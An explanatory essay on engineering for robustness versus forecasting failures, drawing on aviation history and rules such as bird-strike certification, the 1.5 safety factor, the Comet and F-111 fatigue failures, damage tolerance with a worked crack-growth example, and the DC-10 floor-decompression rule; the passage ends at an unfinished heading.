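# Building for robustness instead of forecasting failures: the airplane comparison and its limits

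## What does it mean to build for robustness instead of forecasting failures?

Building for robustness means that engineers decide how much damage or disturbance a system must survive, then design it to survive that much whatever the cause. Forecasting failures means that they list the specific ways a system could fail, estimate how likely each one is, and design against those that look likely enough or bad enough. Airliners are the usual example of robust design, and their safety record makes the method appealing in other fields, such as software and AI. It is still unclear how much of that record is due to the method and how well the method would work in other fields.

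The US federal rule for tail structures, reproduced in eCFR's *Bird strike damage*, requires that an airliner be able to keep flying and land safely after its tail hits an 8-pound bird at a set speed. Nobody can predict which bird will hit which airplane, or when, and regulators do not require manufacturers to do so. The rule contains no list of species and no estimate of how often such a collision happens.

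An engineer working from forecasts would study the birds around each airport, estimate the probability of each kind of collision, and add protection where that probability is high. This is useful if, for example, gulls gather at a landfill beside a runway, because moving the landfill is probably cheaper than strengthening every airplane that lands there. But forecasting helps only against the birds in the model, and the model goes out of date as flocks and flight routes change.

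An airplane that satisfies the rule can still hit more or larger birds than the rule assumed, and it may not survive. Most reported strikes have little or no effect on the flight, according to SKYbrary's *Aircraft Certification for Bird Strike Risk* (2024), an article on an aviation safety reference site. A few, usually with flocks and especially flocks of large birds, damage the aircraft so badly that it cannot continue.

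### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for designing this way goes roughly as follows:

1. The list of possible causes of failure is open-ended, so designers will miss some of them.
2. Many different causes produce the same few effects, such as a hole, a lost engine or a lost signal.
3. Engineers can set a bound on those effects and test whether the system survives them.
4. So they should design against the effects.

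The least controversial part of this approach is its assumption that designers will miss some causes of failure. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016), a book chapter that covers military command systems among others, draws one reason from the sociologist Charles Perrow. When a system has many complicated links, he argues, its parts interact in ways that the designer can neither anticipate nor guard against. A list of the ways each part can fail therefore leaves out some of the ways the whole system can fail.

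The case for robustness depends, more than is usually acknowledged, on the claim that many causes lead to few effects. The claim is easy to believe in aviation. A bird, a hailstone or a piece of burst tire can punch a hole in the skin, and the structure around the hole then has to take over the load. Geese, a maintenance error, volcanic ash or contaminated fuel can stop an engine, and the crew then has to fly on whatever thrust remains. The claim may not be true of other systems. If every cause did a different kind of damage, a designer would gain nothing by focusing on effects instead of causes.

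When the effects are few, engineers can test for them. They can fire a bird carcass from a gas gun at a section of tail, or saw through a stiffener and then load the panel, and see whether the structure holds. To interpret the result, they don't need to know how likely a bird strike or a broken stiffener is. The assumed damage is the amount of damage the design must survive, and the design envelope is the whole range of loads, speeds, impacts and conditions it must withstand. The tests don't guarantee that the structure will hold outside that envelope.

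The argument relies on the effects occurring separately. A twin-engine airplane survives the loss of one engine because the other keeps running, but ash and bad fuel, both in the list above, can affect the two engines at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and testing single losses doesn't protect against it. The argument also relies on damage staying within the limit engineers tested. An intelligent opponent, unlike a goose, looks for the weakest spot in the structure and can choose damage just outside that limit. Even without an opponent, setting the limit takes some forecasting, since someone has to decide that designing for an 8-pound bird is enough.

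### Reliability, redundancy and other terms

Robustness is a system's ability to keep doing its essential job under disturbances, including ones its designers did not anticipate. Other aspects of its performance can suffer. An airliner with a damaged tail still counts as robust if it lands safely, even if it handles badly and lands at the wrong airport.

Reliability, unlike robustness, is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions it normally meets. In a magazine interview, Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), the systems engineer David Woods calls reliability "a record from the past" and objects that people who rely on it assume the future will look the same. A system can be reliable without being robust, like an airplane whose engines almost never stop but that can't survive losing one.

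Redundancy and fail-safe design are ways to make a system robust. Redundancy means having more than one part or path that can do the same job, such as a second engine. A fail-safe system can safely continue or stop when a part fails. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a leak in the brake pipe stops the train. An airplane can't stop safely in flight, so in a fail-safe airframe the remaining structure must carry the load until landing.

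The safety factor is a ratio:

safety factor = load the structure must bear ÷ largest load expected in service

The safety factor for airliners is usually 1.5. If engineers expect a fitting to carry at most 100 kilonewtons in service, they design it to bear 150. The extra 50 covers problems that nobody has listed individually, perhaps an unusually strong gust, a weak batch of metal or a mistake in the stress calculation. The required strength is still a multiple of the expected load, so an error in estimating that load produces a proportional error in the required strength.

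Defense in depth means having several layers of protection, each meant to work if the others fail. An airliner's layers of protection against birds are engines that can take in small birds and keep running, a second engine in case the first fails, and a crew that can glide to a landing if both engines fail.

### Robustness and resilience

"Resilience" is the most confusing of these words because people use it in several ways. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, sorts the uses into four groups. The word can mean a rebound to normal after a shock, robustness, the opposite of brittleness, or a way of organizing networks so that they can keep adapting as conditions change.

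Woods, who helped found the field of resilience engineering after several NASA accidents, mainly contrasts brittleness with its opposite, which he calls graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch at that boundary by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities. In one of his examples, a busy night is within a hospital emergency room's normal range, but a mass-casualty event exceeds it. The emergency room then copes only if it can take over staff and space from the rest of the hospital, which has to be ready to give them up.

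In the Increment interview, he distinguishes robustness, the ability to withstand risks that somebody already understands, from resilience, the ability to extend performance when nobody yet understands the challenge. He points to NASA's Mission Control, whose staff constantly practiced handling anomalies, more to practice teamwork than to rehearse particular failures. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) adds that the shuttle controllers expected the next anomaly to differ from all the ones they had planned for.

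A robust airplane can survive causes nobody listed, even if robustness covers only known risks, because the designer of a tail has to know how hard a blow it can take but not what will deliver it. Any object that does no more damage than the assumed bird falls inside the design envelope, including objects that did not exist when regulators wrote the rule. Woods's distinction matters a great deal when an object does more damage than that, because the tail cannot adapt and only the crew can.

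*Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* distinguishes the two terms differently from Woods, using both to describe how performance changes after an unexpected impact. If two systems perform equally well before the same impact, the more robust one performs better immediately afterwards. If the impact degrades two systems equally, the more resilient one has recovered to a higher level after some period T. By these definitions, an airframe in flight is robust but has almost no resilience, because nobody repairs it during the flight.

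Making a system robust adds weight and expense, and it can also leave the system vulnerable in other ways. Woods discusses a finding by Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle that systems tuned to handle a given set of disturbances tend to be "fragile to unexpected perturbations and design flaws". He adds that as systems grow larger and more interdependent, their average performance improves while the proportion of large collapses rises. Alderson and Doyle (2010) describe a related problem in which designers add complexity to make a system robust, and the added complexity creates new fragilities, just as a backup hydraulic line can itself leak.

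Woods argues that brittle systems would collapse more often if people did not quietly keep them going. He relies on case studies from emergency medicine, web companies, space missions and armies, which are good evidence that such rescues happen and that managers overlook them. The studies do not measure how often rescues happen, so they cannot show how much of any particular safety record comes from people adapting and how much from the design.

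### Taleb on fragility, Gribble on precognition

The comparison with airplanes seems to have no single author. It had appeared in print by September 2000, when Diana Steele used planes as an everyday example in a *Dallas Morning News* article on scientists' attempts to define robustness. Doyle told her that interest in robustness came from a shift from building parts to building systems. He said engineers largely know how the parts work, and the hard problem is getting them to work together.

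Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about uncertainty, probably gave the most general statement of the idea in *Antifragile* (2012). Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications* reprints the main passages. Taleb holds that nobody can compute the odds of rare events with large consequences. It is easier to find out how much harm a shock would do to an object, because one can examine the object now. "Fragility can be measured; risk is not measurable", he writes, though he makes an exception for risk in casinos. By his test, a thing is fragile if it stands to lose more than it gains from random events. Engineers do something similar when they bend a wing in a test rig until it snaps. They learn the breaking load but not when a gust of that strength will come.

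Taleb had earlier recommended working on robustness to errors over improving predictions in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*. He uses the Maginot Line as a warning. After the First World War, the French fortified the route by which the Germans had previously invaded, and in the next war Hitler's army went around it. Taleb says the French had learned from history too precisely.

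The example also weakens his argument a little. A stress test of the Maginot Line under frontal attack would presumably have found it strong. The line was vulnerable to attack from another direction, and a test would have shown this only if someone had thought to include such an attack. Measuring fragility therefore also requires a list, in this case of stresses. The advantage over forecasting is that this list may be much shorter than the list of events that could cause the stresses. That is true of wings, but it has to be argued separately for anything else.

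Taleb's goal is what he calls antifragility, the ability to use shocks to regenerate, rather than robustness. He argues that perfect robustness is unattainable and that anything with the slightest vulnerability eventually breaks, so only things that regenerate this way can last. He says living things can be antifragile, unlike inert objects such as a stapler. An airframe is also inert, so gusts don't make it stronger, though aircraft designers do follow his more modest advice to add redundancy and distrust optimization.

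Computer scientists had reached a similar view from practical trouble. In *Robustness in complex systems*, a paper for a workshop on operating systems, Gribble (2001) argued that designers commonly take a "fundamentally flawed" approach, in which they try to predict a system's operating environment and the ways it will fail, and build its basic mechanisms around those predictions. As the system grows, loose connections between its components multiply, and small disturbances begin to have large effects. In a reading summary of the paper, Andy Huang quotes Gribble's term for this approach, "precognition", and Gribble's warning that a system that seeks robustness "solely through precognition is prone to fragility".

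Gribble's evidence came from a storage system that spread data over many machines, called bricks. Huang describes three ways in which it broke down:

- When the system ran close to capacity, slight differences in load left some bricks behind on garbage collection, the routine by which a program reclaims memory it no longer needs. The backlog slowed those bricks further. Because bricks in a group had to agree before committing a change, a few slow ones dragged down the whole group.
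- All the bricks ran the same code, so a single bug that always struck under the same conditions brought all of them down.
- The software had a slow memory leak, meaning that it gradually failed to release memory. The operators had started every brick at the same time and balanced the load evenly, so all of them ran out of memory at nearly the same moment. As the first ones failed, their work moved to the survivors, which then leaked faster.

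The design assumed that bricks would fail independently. Identical code broke that assumption, and so did balancing work evenly, which sounds like good engineering. The example shows how a system with plenty of spare machines can have much less redundancy than the number of machines suggests, but one storage system cannot show that the usual way of designing is flawed in general.

Because of the word "solely", Gribble's warning does not reject all prediction, and some of his remedies need a good deal of it. He recommends spare capacity, but it is hard to know how much to add without predicting the load. He recommends turning requests away before the system saturates, which requires knowing where saturation begins. He also suggests that systems monitor themselves and adjust when their behavior looks abnormal. His advice to plan for failure comes closest to the aircraft designer's method. It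 includes transactions that protect data when a machine fails partway through a task, and deliberate reboots that clear a machine's internal state, including leaked memory, even if no one has found the leak.

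## Why do aircraft designers assume that cracks are already there?

Aircraft engineers plan for cracks before anyone has found one, much as Gribble did with memory leaks. They assume that an airframe, even a new one that has passed every inspection, already contains cracks, and they decide how often to look for them by calculating how fast they would grow. Engineers adopted this approach, called damage tolerance, after several airplanes broke up long before the age at which tests had suggested they would wear out.

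### Where the factor of 1.5 came from

For the first decades of flight, designers worried mainly about a single large load, such as a violent gust or a hard pull out of a dive. They still start with such loads. The limit load is the largest load they expect in service, and the ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* sets that factor at 1.5 for US airliners unless another rule specifies a different one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires the structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent bending and to hold ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. An airplane can therefore meet the rule even if ultimate load leaves it too bent to fly again.

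Nobody calculated the safety factor of 1.5. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) traced its history for the US Air Force. Wilbur Wright wrote to his father in 1900 that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s engineers spoke of a factor of about 2, though they had only a rough idea of the loads that pilots imposed. In 1924 the Army pilot James Doolittle reached 7.8 g, or 7.8 times the airplane's weight, in a pursuit plane designed for 8.5 g, which left a margin of 9 percent instead of the 100 percent that a factor of 2 implies.

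More measurements did not settle which factor of safety to use. Engineers measured the tail loads on another pursuit plane, the PW-9, in hard maneuvers and found that they were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report on the tests assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another assumed 1.5 and cited the same data as support for it. Muller and Schmid comment that nobody could have justified either value statistically. The Air Corps applied 1.5 to tail loads in 1930 and made it a general requirement in March 1934. By then pilots were regularly flying to two-thirds of the ultimate load without their airplanes breaking up.

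Some writers trace the factor of 1.5 to an aluminum alloy that breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it begins to stretch permanently. This is probably wrong, since the Air Corps had already used 1.5 for tails, and the alloy then in use would have given a factor of about 1.7. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps structural specification of 1936, said the number was an opinion about what service flying was like, so its long use is better evidence for it than its origin.

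Engineers also disagree about what the factor is for. In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering center, seriously considered lowering it. He dropped the idea after hearing that the factor covered many uncertainties, including fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, rejects much of that explanation. They say the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, weak metal or misdrilled holes, and if it happens to save an airplane from one of those, that is "merely a serendipitous occurrence". The disagreement is mostly about what a designer may count on. The extra strength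 is there whatever the problem is, but a designer who relies on it to make up for sloppy calculations has less left for gusts.

The margin has worked well against single large loads, though it has limits. Zipay and colleagues describe a Boeing 727 that went into a spiral dive over Michigan in 1979. It lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and exceeded its Mach limit, but the crew landed it and everyone survived. They also list a Boeing 707 that broke up over Japan in 1966 in turbulence far beyond its design limit.

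Metal can also fail under loads well below the limit if they recur often enough, much as a paper clip breaks after repeated bending. This is called fatigue, and a safety margin on the largest load gives no known margin on the number of flights. According to Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, designers were slow to notice fatigue because early airplanes rarely flew long enough to suffer from it, and because engineers learned from many early textbooks that their job was done once the structure was strong enough.

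### Safe life and the Comet

Safe-life design was the first systematic answer to fatigue. Engineers test a part to forecast how long it will last, set a safe limit in flights or hours, and retire or overhaul the part before it reaches that limit. De Havilland designed the Comet, the first jet airliner, this way, aiming for a life of 10,000 pressurization cycles. In each cycle, the cabin is pressurized for a flight and then depressurized.

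On January 10, 1954, a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Airlines withdrew the fleet while de Havilland modified it "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", as quoted in the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Those possibilities included gusts, control-surface flutter, engine fire, a broken turbine blade and wing fatigue, but not cabin fatigue. Comets went back into service on March 23. On April 8, another broke up after leaving Rome and fell into the sea near Naples, killing 21.

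This is a clear example of how an attempt to forecast failures can go wrong. The engineers had every reason to list the possible causes thoroughly, and they appear to have done so, but their list left out the actual cause.

Investigators then put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of repeated flights. Water barely compresses, so a rupture in the tank would not blow the cabin apart as it had in the air, and they could repair the fuselage and continue the test. This aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. After 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, or 3,060 in all, the cabin failed at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window. The investigators used the result to decide where to search for more of the Elba wreckage, and within hours of moving to the new area, searchers recovered a piece with two similar windows and clear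 signs of fatigue. The same explanation appeared to fit the Naples crash, but the investigators had too little wreckage from it to be certain.

The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurized flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Yet the fuselage de Havilland tested in 1953 had lasted 16,000 cycles before it, too, failed from fatigue at a window corner. That failure did not worry anyone because the airplane was to fly only 10,000 cycles.

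The 16,000 cycles were misleading because de Havilland ran the fatigue test on a fuselage that earlier pressure tests had made more resistant to fatigue. British rules required the company to test the cabin at 1.33 times its working pressure. To be careful, de Havilland tested it at twice the working pressure, pushing the same fuselage above working pressure about 30 times, and then gave it another 2,000 cycles at slightly more than working pressure. The overpressure strained the metal at the window corners enough to increase its fatigue resistance, an effect called cold-working. The Comets that carried passengers had never had this treatment, so their window corners were weaker than the ones in the test.

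De Havilland had also calculated the stress near the window corners and got less than half of what the metal could bear. But this was an average over the area around each corner, and the stress at the corner itself was much higher. The company did not think further calculation would be more accurate and preferred to rely on testing. The test that should have exposed the error in the calculation was also flawed, so the error went unnoticed.

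British regulators changed their rules in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a cabin that had not been through strength tests. That dealt with the particular mistake, but safe-life design still depended on the tested airplane being like the ones in service, and it was hard to know all the ways they might differ.

### Several load paths

Boeing and some other manufacturers were already designing pressurized airliners to be fail-safe, with several members sharing the load and features that stop or turn a running crack. Designers of such structures assume that a part has broken and test or calculate whether the rest holds, so they don't have to predict when it will break. This often makes the structure heavier and more complicated. US civil rules of the time allowed a manufacturer to show either that a structure was fail-safe or that it would stay free of fatigue cracks throughout its service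 life.

This is close to the general argument for robustness, with a broken member as the assumed damage. But it has a gap, because once one member breaks, the others carry more load and crack sooner. Lincoln reports that the US Air Force learned this from the loss of an F-4 fighter in Nevada in 1973. A structure with a second load path is fail-safe only if an inspector finds the broken member before the second path fails.

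### The F-111 and the assumed flaw

The Air Force had by then used safe-life design for more than a decade. It adopted the method after losing B-47 bombers to fatigue, two of them on the same day, March 13, 1958. Engineers applied simulated flight loads to a test airframe and divided the hours it survived by a scatter factor, usually four, because supposedly identical structures last for different lengths of time. To clear a fighter for 4,000 hours, they needed a test airframe to survive 16,000.

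To choose a scatter factor, designers must forecast how much fatigue lives will vary. According to Lincoln, a factor of about 3.5 is enough for aluminum under one set of assumptions, while high-strength steel may need as much as 13. A factor of four would not have saved the Comet. Dividing de Havilland's 16,000 cycles by four still allows 4,000 flights, more than three times as many as the Elba aircraft had made.

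The F-111, a fighter-bomber with wings that swing back for high speed, went through this process in 1968 and 1969. Its structure relied heavily on high-strength steel. The box that joins the wings failed three times in testing, and the contractor modified it each time. A new box then survived 16,000 simulated hours. Because the test loads were harsher than those expected in service, the Air Force took this as proof of a 6,000-hour life.

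On December 22, 1969, an F-111 with about 100 flight hours lost its left wing as the pilot pulled up from a rocket-firing pass. Metallurgists found a flaw in the steel fitting on which the wing pivoted. It had probably formed as the part cooled after forging, and a fatigue crack had grown from it. The manufacturer had inspected the part in three ways, and all three had missed the flaw:

- Magnetic inspection failed because the part was so large and oddly shaped that the magnetic field was too weak at the flaw.
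- Ultrasonic inspection could not detect a flaw lying at that angle to the surface.
- X-rays probably failed because the crack was tight and badly oriented.

A larger scatter factor would not have helped. Dividing the 16,000 test hours by 13 instead of four still gives about 1,200 hours, roughly twelve times what the airplane had flown. The test measured how long a sound fitting lasts, but this fitting left the factory with a crack, so the test result was little guide to how long it would last.

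The Air Force grounded the fleet and then tested every airplane by loading its wings to the design limit at −40°C. Steel becomes more brittle as it gets colder, so a smaller crack is enough to break it. A part that survives the test has no crack above a certain size. In warmer air the part can tolerate a larger crack, and engineers can calculate how many hours a crack would take to grow from the largest size that could pass the test to the size that would break the part in flight. The airplane can fly for that long before the next test, whether or not it has a crack.

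Lincoln counts eleven airplanes that suffered major failures in these tests over the life of the program, and he writes that each would have failed in service before reaching the life validated by the fatigue tests. This is strong evidence against safe life for the steels in this airplane, because every aircraft was tested and the failures were spread over the fleet. It is weaker evidence about ordinary aluminum structures, which tolerate cracks better. Lincoln also thinks that if the F-111 had been the only failure, the Air Force would probably have dismissed the flaw as a one-time event and kept its method.

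Instead, the Air Force generalized the idea behind the cold test. Designers now had to assume that the structure contained a flaw from the start and show that the flaw would not become dangerous too soon. By 2000, Air Force guidance called for a structure that could last two design lifetimes while a crack grew slowly from 1.27 millimeters (a twentieth of an inch). The assumed crack could stand for a forging flaw, a drill scratch or a dent from a dropped tool, as long as the real damage was no worse. Safe-life design had ignored these flaws, which engineers call "rogue" flaws.

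During the 1970s and 1980s, the Air Force analyzed all its major aircraft this way, which took more than a million hours of labor. The analyses gave maintenance crews a schedule for where, when and how to look for cracks.

### Lusaka and the civil rule

Airliner designers relied on fail-safe structures until a crash showed how much that method could miss. On May 14, 1977, a Dan-Air Boeing 707 cargo plane was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, when the right half of its horizontal tail came off. The plane pitched down and dived into the ground, killing all six people on board. It was 14 years old and had made 16,723 flights.

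FAA's *Boeing 707-300* traces the accident to changes in the tail. The rear spar is the beam that carries most of the tail's load, and in earlier 707s it had two chords, which are strong metal strips running along it. Boeing had shown in tests that the tail survived the failure of the upper chord. Boeing added a third chord for the larger tail of the 707-300, but it relied on the earlier tests and on calculation instead of testing the new design. The calculation assumed a break at the upper lug, where the spar joins the fuselage.

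Flight tests then showed that the tail twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of the aluminum upper skin with stainless steel. The much stiffer steel made the tail stronger against a single load but more prone to fatigue, because it passed more load through the fasteners into the spar. A crack started at a fastener hole about 14 inches outboard of the attachment, in a place that Boeing had not analyzed.

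The UK Accidents Investigation Branch's inquiry, led by Wilkinson, concluded in *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (1979) that the tail could not count as fail-safe. Once the chord broke, the structure could not carry the flight loads long enough for a scheduled inspection to reveal the break. The inspections would probably have caught a completely broken chord, but they were not good enough to find a partial crack. Nobody had fatigue-tested this tail, because neither US nor British law required such tests for structures declared fail-safe.

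Fail-safe designers had therefore stopped forecasting when a part would break, but they still forecast which part would break and where. They also assumed that somebody would notice the break. A survey after the crash found cracks in the same chord on 38 of the 521 airplanes of this model, so the Dan-Air tail was not an isolated case.

The crack took about 7,200 flights to develop, and for about 3,500 of those it was spreading across the exposed surface of the chord. After the accident, the FAA ordered inspections of the chord every 375 flights. On that schedule, inspectors would have had about nine chances to find the crack while it crossed the surface. They could have caught it in time if they had known where to look and how long they had.

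The FAA introduced a damage-tolerance requirement for new airliners on December 1, 1978. Manufacturers had to evaluate how a damaged structure would behave and use the results to set inspections or other procedures. According to the FAA's account of the Lusaka crash, many people regard it as the final catalyst for the rule. The crash cannot have been the origin, because the FAA's *Damage-Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* records that the agency gave notice of a review on November 18, 1976, six months before the crash. The military experience and the growing age of the airliner fleet probably mattered too.

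A later version of the rule, *Damage-tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires manufacturers to show that they will avoid catastrophic failure from fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects or accidental damage throughout the airplane's operational life. This covers forging flaws like the one in the F-111.

The Federal Register (1998) describes safe life as the alternative to a damage-tolerance evaluation, and manufacturers still use it where damage tolerance is impractical. Landing gear is the usual example, since its very strong steel can break from a crack too small to find reliably. For large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fatigue Tolerance Evaluation of Metallic Structure* requires both inspections and a retirement time, or an approved equivalent.

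### Calculating when to look

To set an inspection schedule, engineers need to know how long a crack takes to grow from a size that inspectors might miss to a size that breaks the part. A common formula for the rate of growth is

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the size of the crack and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is how much the crack grows in one cycle. C and m are constants that engineers measure by growing cracks in samples of the metal. ΔK describes how strongly each cycle works on the tip of the crack:

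ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Δσ is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. This version applies to a crack in the middle of a wide, flat plate, where a is half the crack's length. For a crack at a fastener hole, the formula needs a correction for the crack's shape and surroundings.

Suppose that m = 3, that C = 10⁻¹⁰ when crack size is in meters and ΔK in MPa√m, and that each flight produces one cycle with a stress range of 100 MPa. These numbers are illustrative. Suppose also that inspectors could miss a 2 mm crack and that the part breaks when the crack reaches 50 mm.

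At 2 mm, ΔK is about 7.9 MPa√m and the crack grows by about 0.00005 mm per flight. At 50 mm, ΔK is about 40 and the crack grows by about 0.006 mm per flight, or 125 times as fast. To find the total time, put the second formula into the first and add up the growth over all the sizes in between:

N = 2 ÷ (CΔσ³π^1.5) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

With a starting size a₀ of 0.002 m and a final size a₁ of 0.05 m, this gives

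N ≈ 3,592 × (22.36 − 4.47) ≈ 64,000 flights

An inspection at 64,000 flights would be too late, and a single inspection shortly before then might miss the crack. Dividing by three gives an inspection about every 21,000 flights. If the crack was 2 mm long by this measure at the start, it would grow as follows:

| Flights | Crack size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 mm |
| 21,000 | 3.7 mm |
| 42,000 | 8.8 mm |
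| 63,000 | 43 mm |
| 64,000 | 50 mm |

Inspectors get two good chances to find the crack, and a third just before the part breaks. Lincoln says that engineers base their calculations on a 90 percent probability of detection. If the first two inspections each had that probability and were independent, both would miss the crack about once in a hundred times. But they may not be independent, because a crack at a bad angle for one ultrasonic inspection will probably be at a bad angle for the next.

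The crack is assumed, like the 8-pound bird, so the calculation doesn't estimate whether it exists, when it started or what caused it. The calculation does still forecast the crack's growth, and that forecast is sensitive to the stress range. With m = 3, the growth rate depends on the cube of the stress range, so a stress range 10 percent higher than expected cuts the 64,000 flights to about 48,000. If it is 50 percent higher, the part breaks after about 19,000 flights, before the first inspection.

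By comparison, a mistake about the final size matters little in this example. If the part could survive a crack of 100 mm instead of 50, it would last only about 5,000 flights longer, because the crack is growing so quickly by then. If inspectors could reliably find a crack of 1 mm instead of 2, the available time would increase by about 33,000 flights.

The KC-135, an Air Force tanker related to the 707, shows how wrong a forecast about cracks can be. Its lower wing skins were made of a more brittle alloy than the 707's and carried stresses about 50 percent higher. In a fatigue test in 1962, the wing lasted 55,080 hours. In service, cracks suddenly ran through the lower skins of fourteen airplanes after only 1,800 to 5,000 hours.

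Lincoln compares the 1962 test with a later, more realistic one. In 1962, engineers applied 90 percent of limit load every 200 flights, and such occasional high loads slow later crack growth. In 1972 they applied only 62 percent and found 1,060 cracks instead of 367. As with the Comet, harsh loading had made the test structure seem more resistant to cracking than the fleet was. The simple formula above omits this effect. Even the 1972 test was a poor predictor of when cracks would appear in service.

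Engineers also have to forecast how people will use the airplane. Flight tests after the Lusaka crash showed that deploying the speed brakes on landing put significantly different loads on the 707's tail from those in the original design. The Air Force's training command changed how it flew the T-38 trainer without telling the maintenance engineers, so they kept the old inspection intervals, and the Air Force then lost one of the planes.

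The calculation also follows one crack at a time, but many small cracks can join up on an old airframe, as they did on an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in 1988. AIN's *FAA Issues Final Transport Category Fatigue Rule* (2010) describes a rule that addresses this by giving each new type of airliner a "limit of validity". According to FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), the limit applies to the engineering data that support the maintenance program. An airplane that reaches the limit may not fly again unless someone justifies an extension with additional maintenance, even if inspectors have found no cracks.

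## How can a design rule cover causes that nobody has listed?

A design rule can cover unlisted causes by specifying the damage an airplane must withstand, whatever caused it. Damage tolerance does this for cracks, which usually grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Other damage happens suddenly during a flight, and the airplane has to survive it without anyone inspecting it first. The US requirements for airliners, collected in eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*, include several rules for sudden damage.

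If the loss of a removable bolt could prevent a safe flight and landing, the bolt must have two separate locking devices, whatever might loosen it. Designers of landing gear must assume that any one tire on a multi-wheel unit is flat, or any two on a unit with four or more wheels. This rule applies whether the cause is a nail, worn tread, hot brakes or something else. It reduces most of the landing loads that the gear must then bear to 60 percent of the usual value with one flat tire and 50 percent with two. This is probably because the hardest landing is unlikely to coincide with flat tires, so even this rule includes a small forecast.

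### A hole of a fixed size

On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London, and a few minutes later its rear cargo door blew open. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down into the hold. The cables that controlled the tail ran beneath that floor, and the collapse cut or jammed them. The airplane dived into a forest, killing all 346 people on board.

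The same type of door had come open on an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario in 1972. Part of the floor collapsed then too, but enough of the controls still worked for the crew to land. The manufacturer addressed the known cause by trying to make the door harder to close wrongly, and it left the floor much as it was. An airplane whose floor could survive a large hole in the hold would have been safe from a badly latched door and anything else that made such a hole.

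A small difference in pressure can break a floor. A difference of 1 pound per square inch puts 144 pounds on every square foot, or 72,000 pounds on a stretch of floor 10 feet wide and 50 feet long. Designers can make the floor stronger, or they can add vents so that the pressure above and below evens out before the floor breaks.

The present rule covers every part whose failure could interfere with continued safe flight and landing. Each must withstand a sudden loss of pressure "through an opening in any compartment at any operating altitude". A formula gives the size of the opening:

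Ho = P × As

P = As ÷ 6,240 + 0.024

Ho is the largest hole, in square feet, that the designer must assume, and As is the largest cross-section of the pressurized fuselage. P is therefore the fraction of the cross-section that the hole takes up. Ho need not exceed 20 square feet.

A fuselage about 13 feet across, roughly the size of a single-aisle airliner, has a cross-section of about 130 square feet. P is then 0.0448, and the hole is 5.8 square feet. For a wide-body fuselage with a cross-section of 300 square feet, P is 0.0721. That gives a hole of 21.6 square feet, which exceeds the cap, so the designer assumes 20. The cap takes effect at a cross-section of about 286 square feet. Below that size, the hole grows proportionally faster than the cross-section because P also rises.

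The formula does not refer to doors, corrosion or collisions. Even if a manufacturer proved that its cargo door could never open in flight, the floor would still have to survive the hole.

But the formula gives only one of the openings that designers must consider. Another is the hole that a piece of a disintegrating engine would make, a cause that the rule names. A third is the largest opening from any airplane or equipment failure that they have not shown to be extremely improbable. When they estimate that probability, they have to allow for people who open a door by accident or close it improperly. The formula therefore sets a minimum, because forecasting can add a larger opening to the requirement but cannot remove the one that the formula gives.

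The Turkish Airlines crash very likely contributed to this rule, which came six years later and addresses the way the plane's floor failed. The dates alone do not show how much it contributed. FAA's *Decompression Criteria for Interior Compartments* (2023) dates the requirement for floors, bulkheads and partitions to September 1980, but its history of the rule does not mention the crash.

### Why some walls may fail

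Designing every part of an airplane to withstand a fixed amount of damage can make the airplane less safe. The hole rule covered partitions as well as floors, including the light walls around lavatories, private suites and crew rest areas. If a 20-square-foot hole opens inside a lavatory, the air rushes out so quickly that it puts a very high load on the walls. Stronger walls might pass that load to the floor, which could then break. Replacing the lavatory door with a curtain would let the air through, but the FAA accepted that a lavatory needs a solid door.

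In 2023 the agency therefore amended the rule. Partitions around the formula hole may now fail if designing them to survive would be impractical and their failure would not interfere with continued safe flight and landing. The FAA had already approved several such designs case by case, so the change was a modest one.

The exception is also narrow. Where practical, partitions must still survive smaller holes, for instance by having extra vents. Designers must take reasonable precautions for people nearby, such as tying a panel down with lanyards or making it fail away from the seats. Airbus and Boeing asked for the same relief for holes made by engine fragments, but the FAA refused, pointing out that such fragments strike only near the engines, so a manufacturer can put small compartments elsewhere. Knowing the cause helped here because it showed where the damage would be.

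The hole rule protects the airplane, and so protects most of the people on board. It gives less protection to a person right beside the hole, a risk the FAA had knowingly accepted by 1988. Somebody therefore has to decide which parts are not essential and which risks are acceptable.

### Any one part can fail

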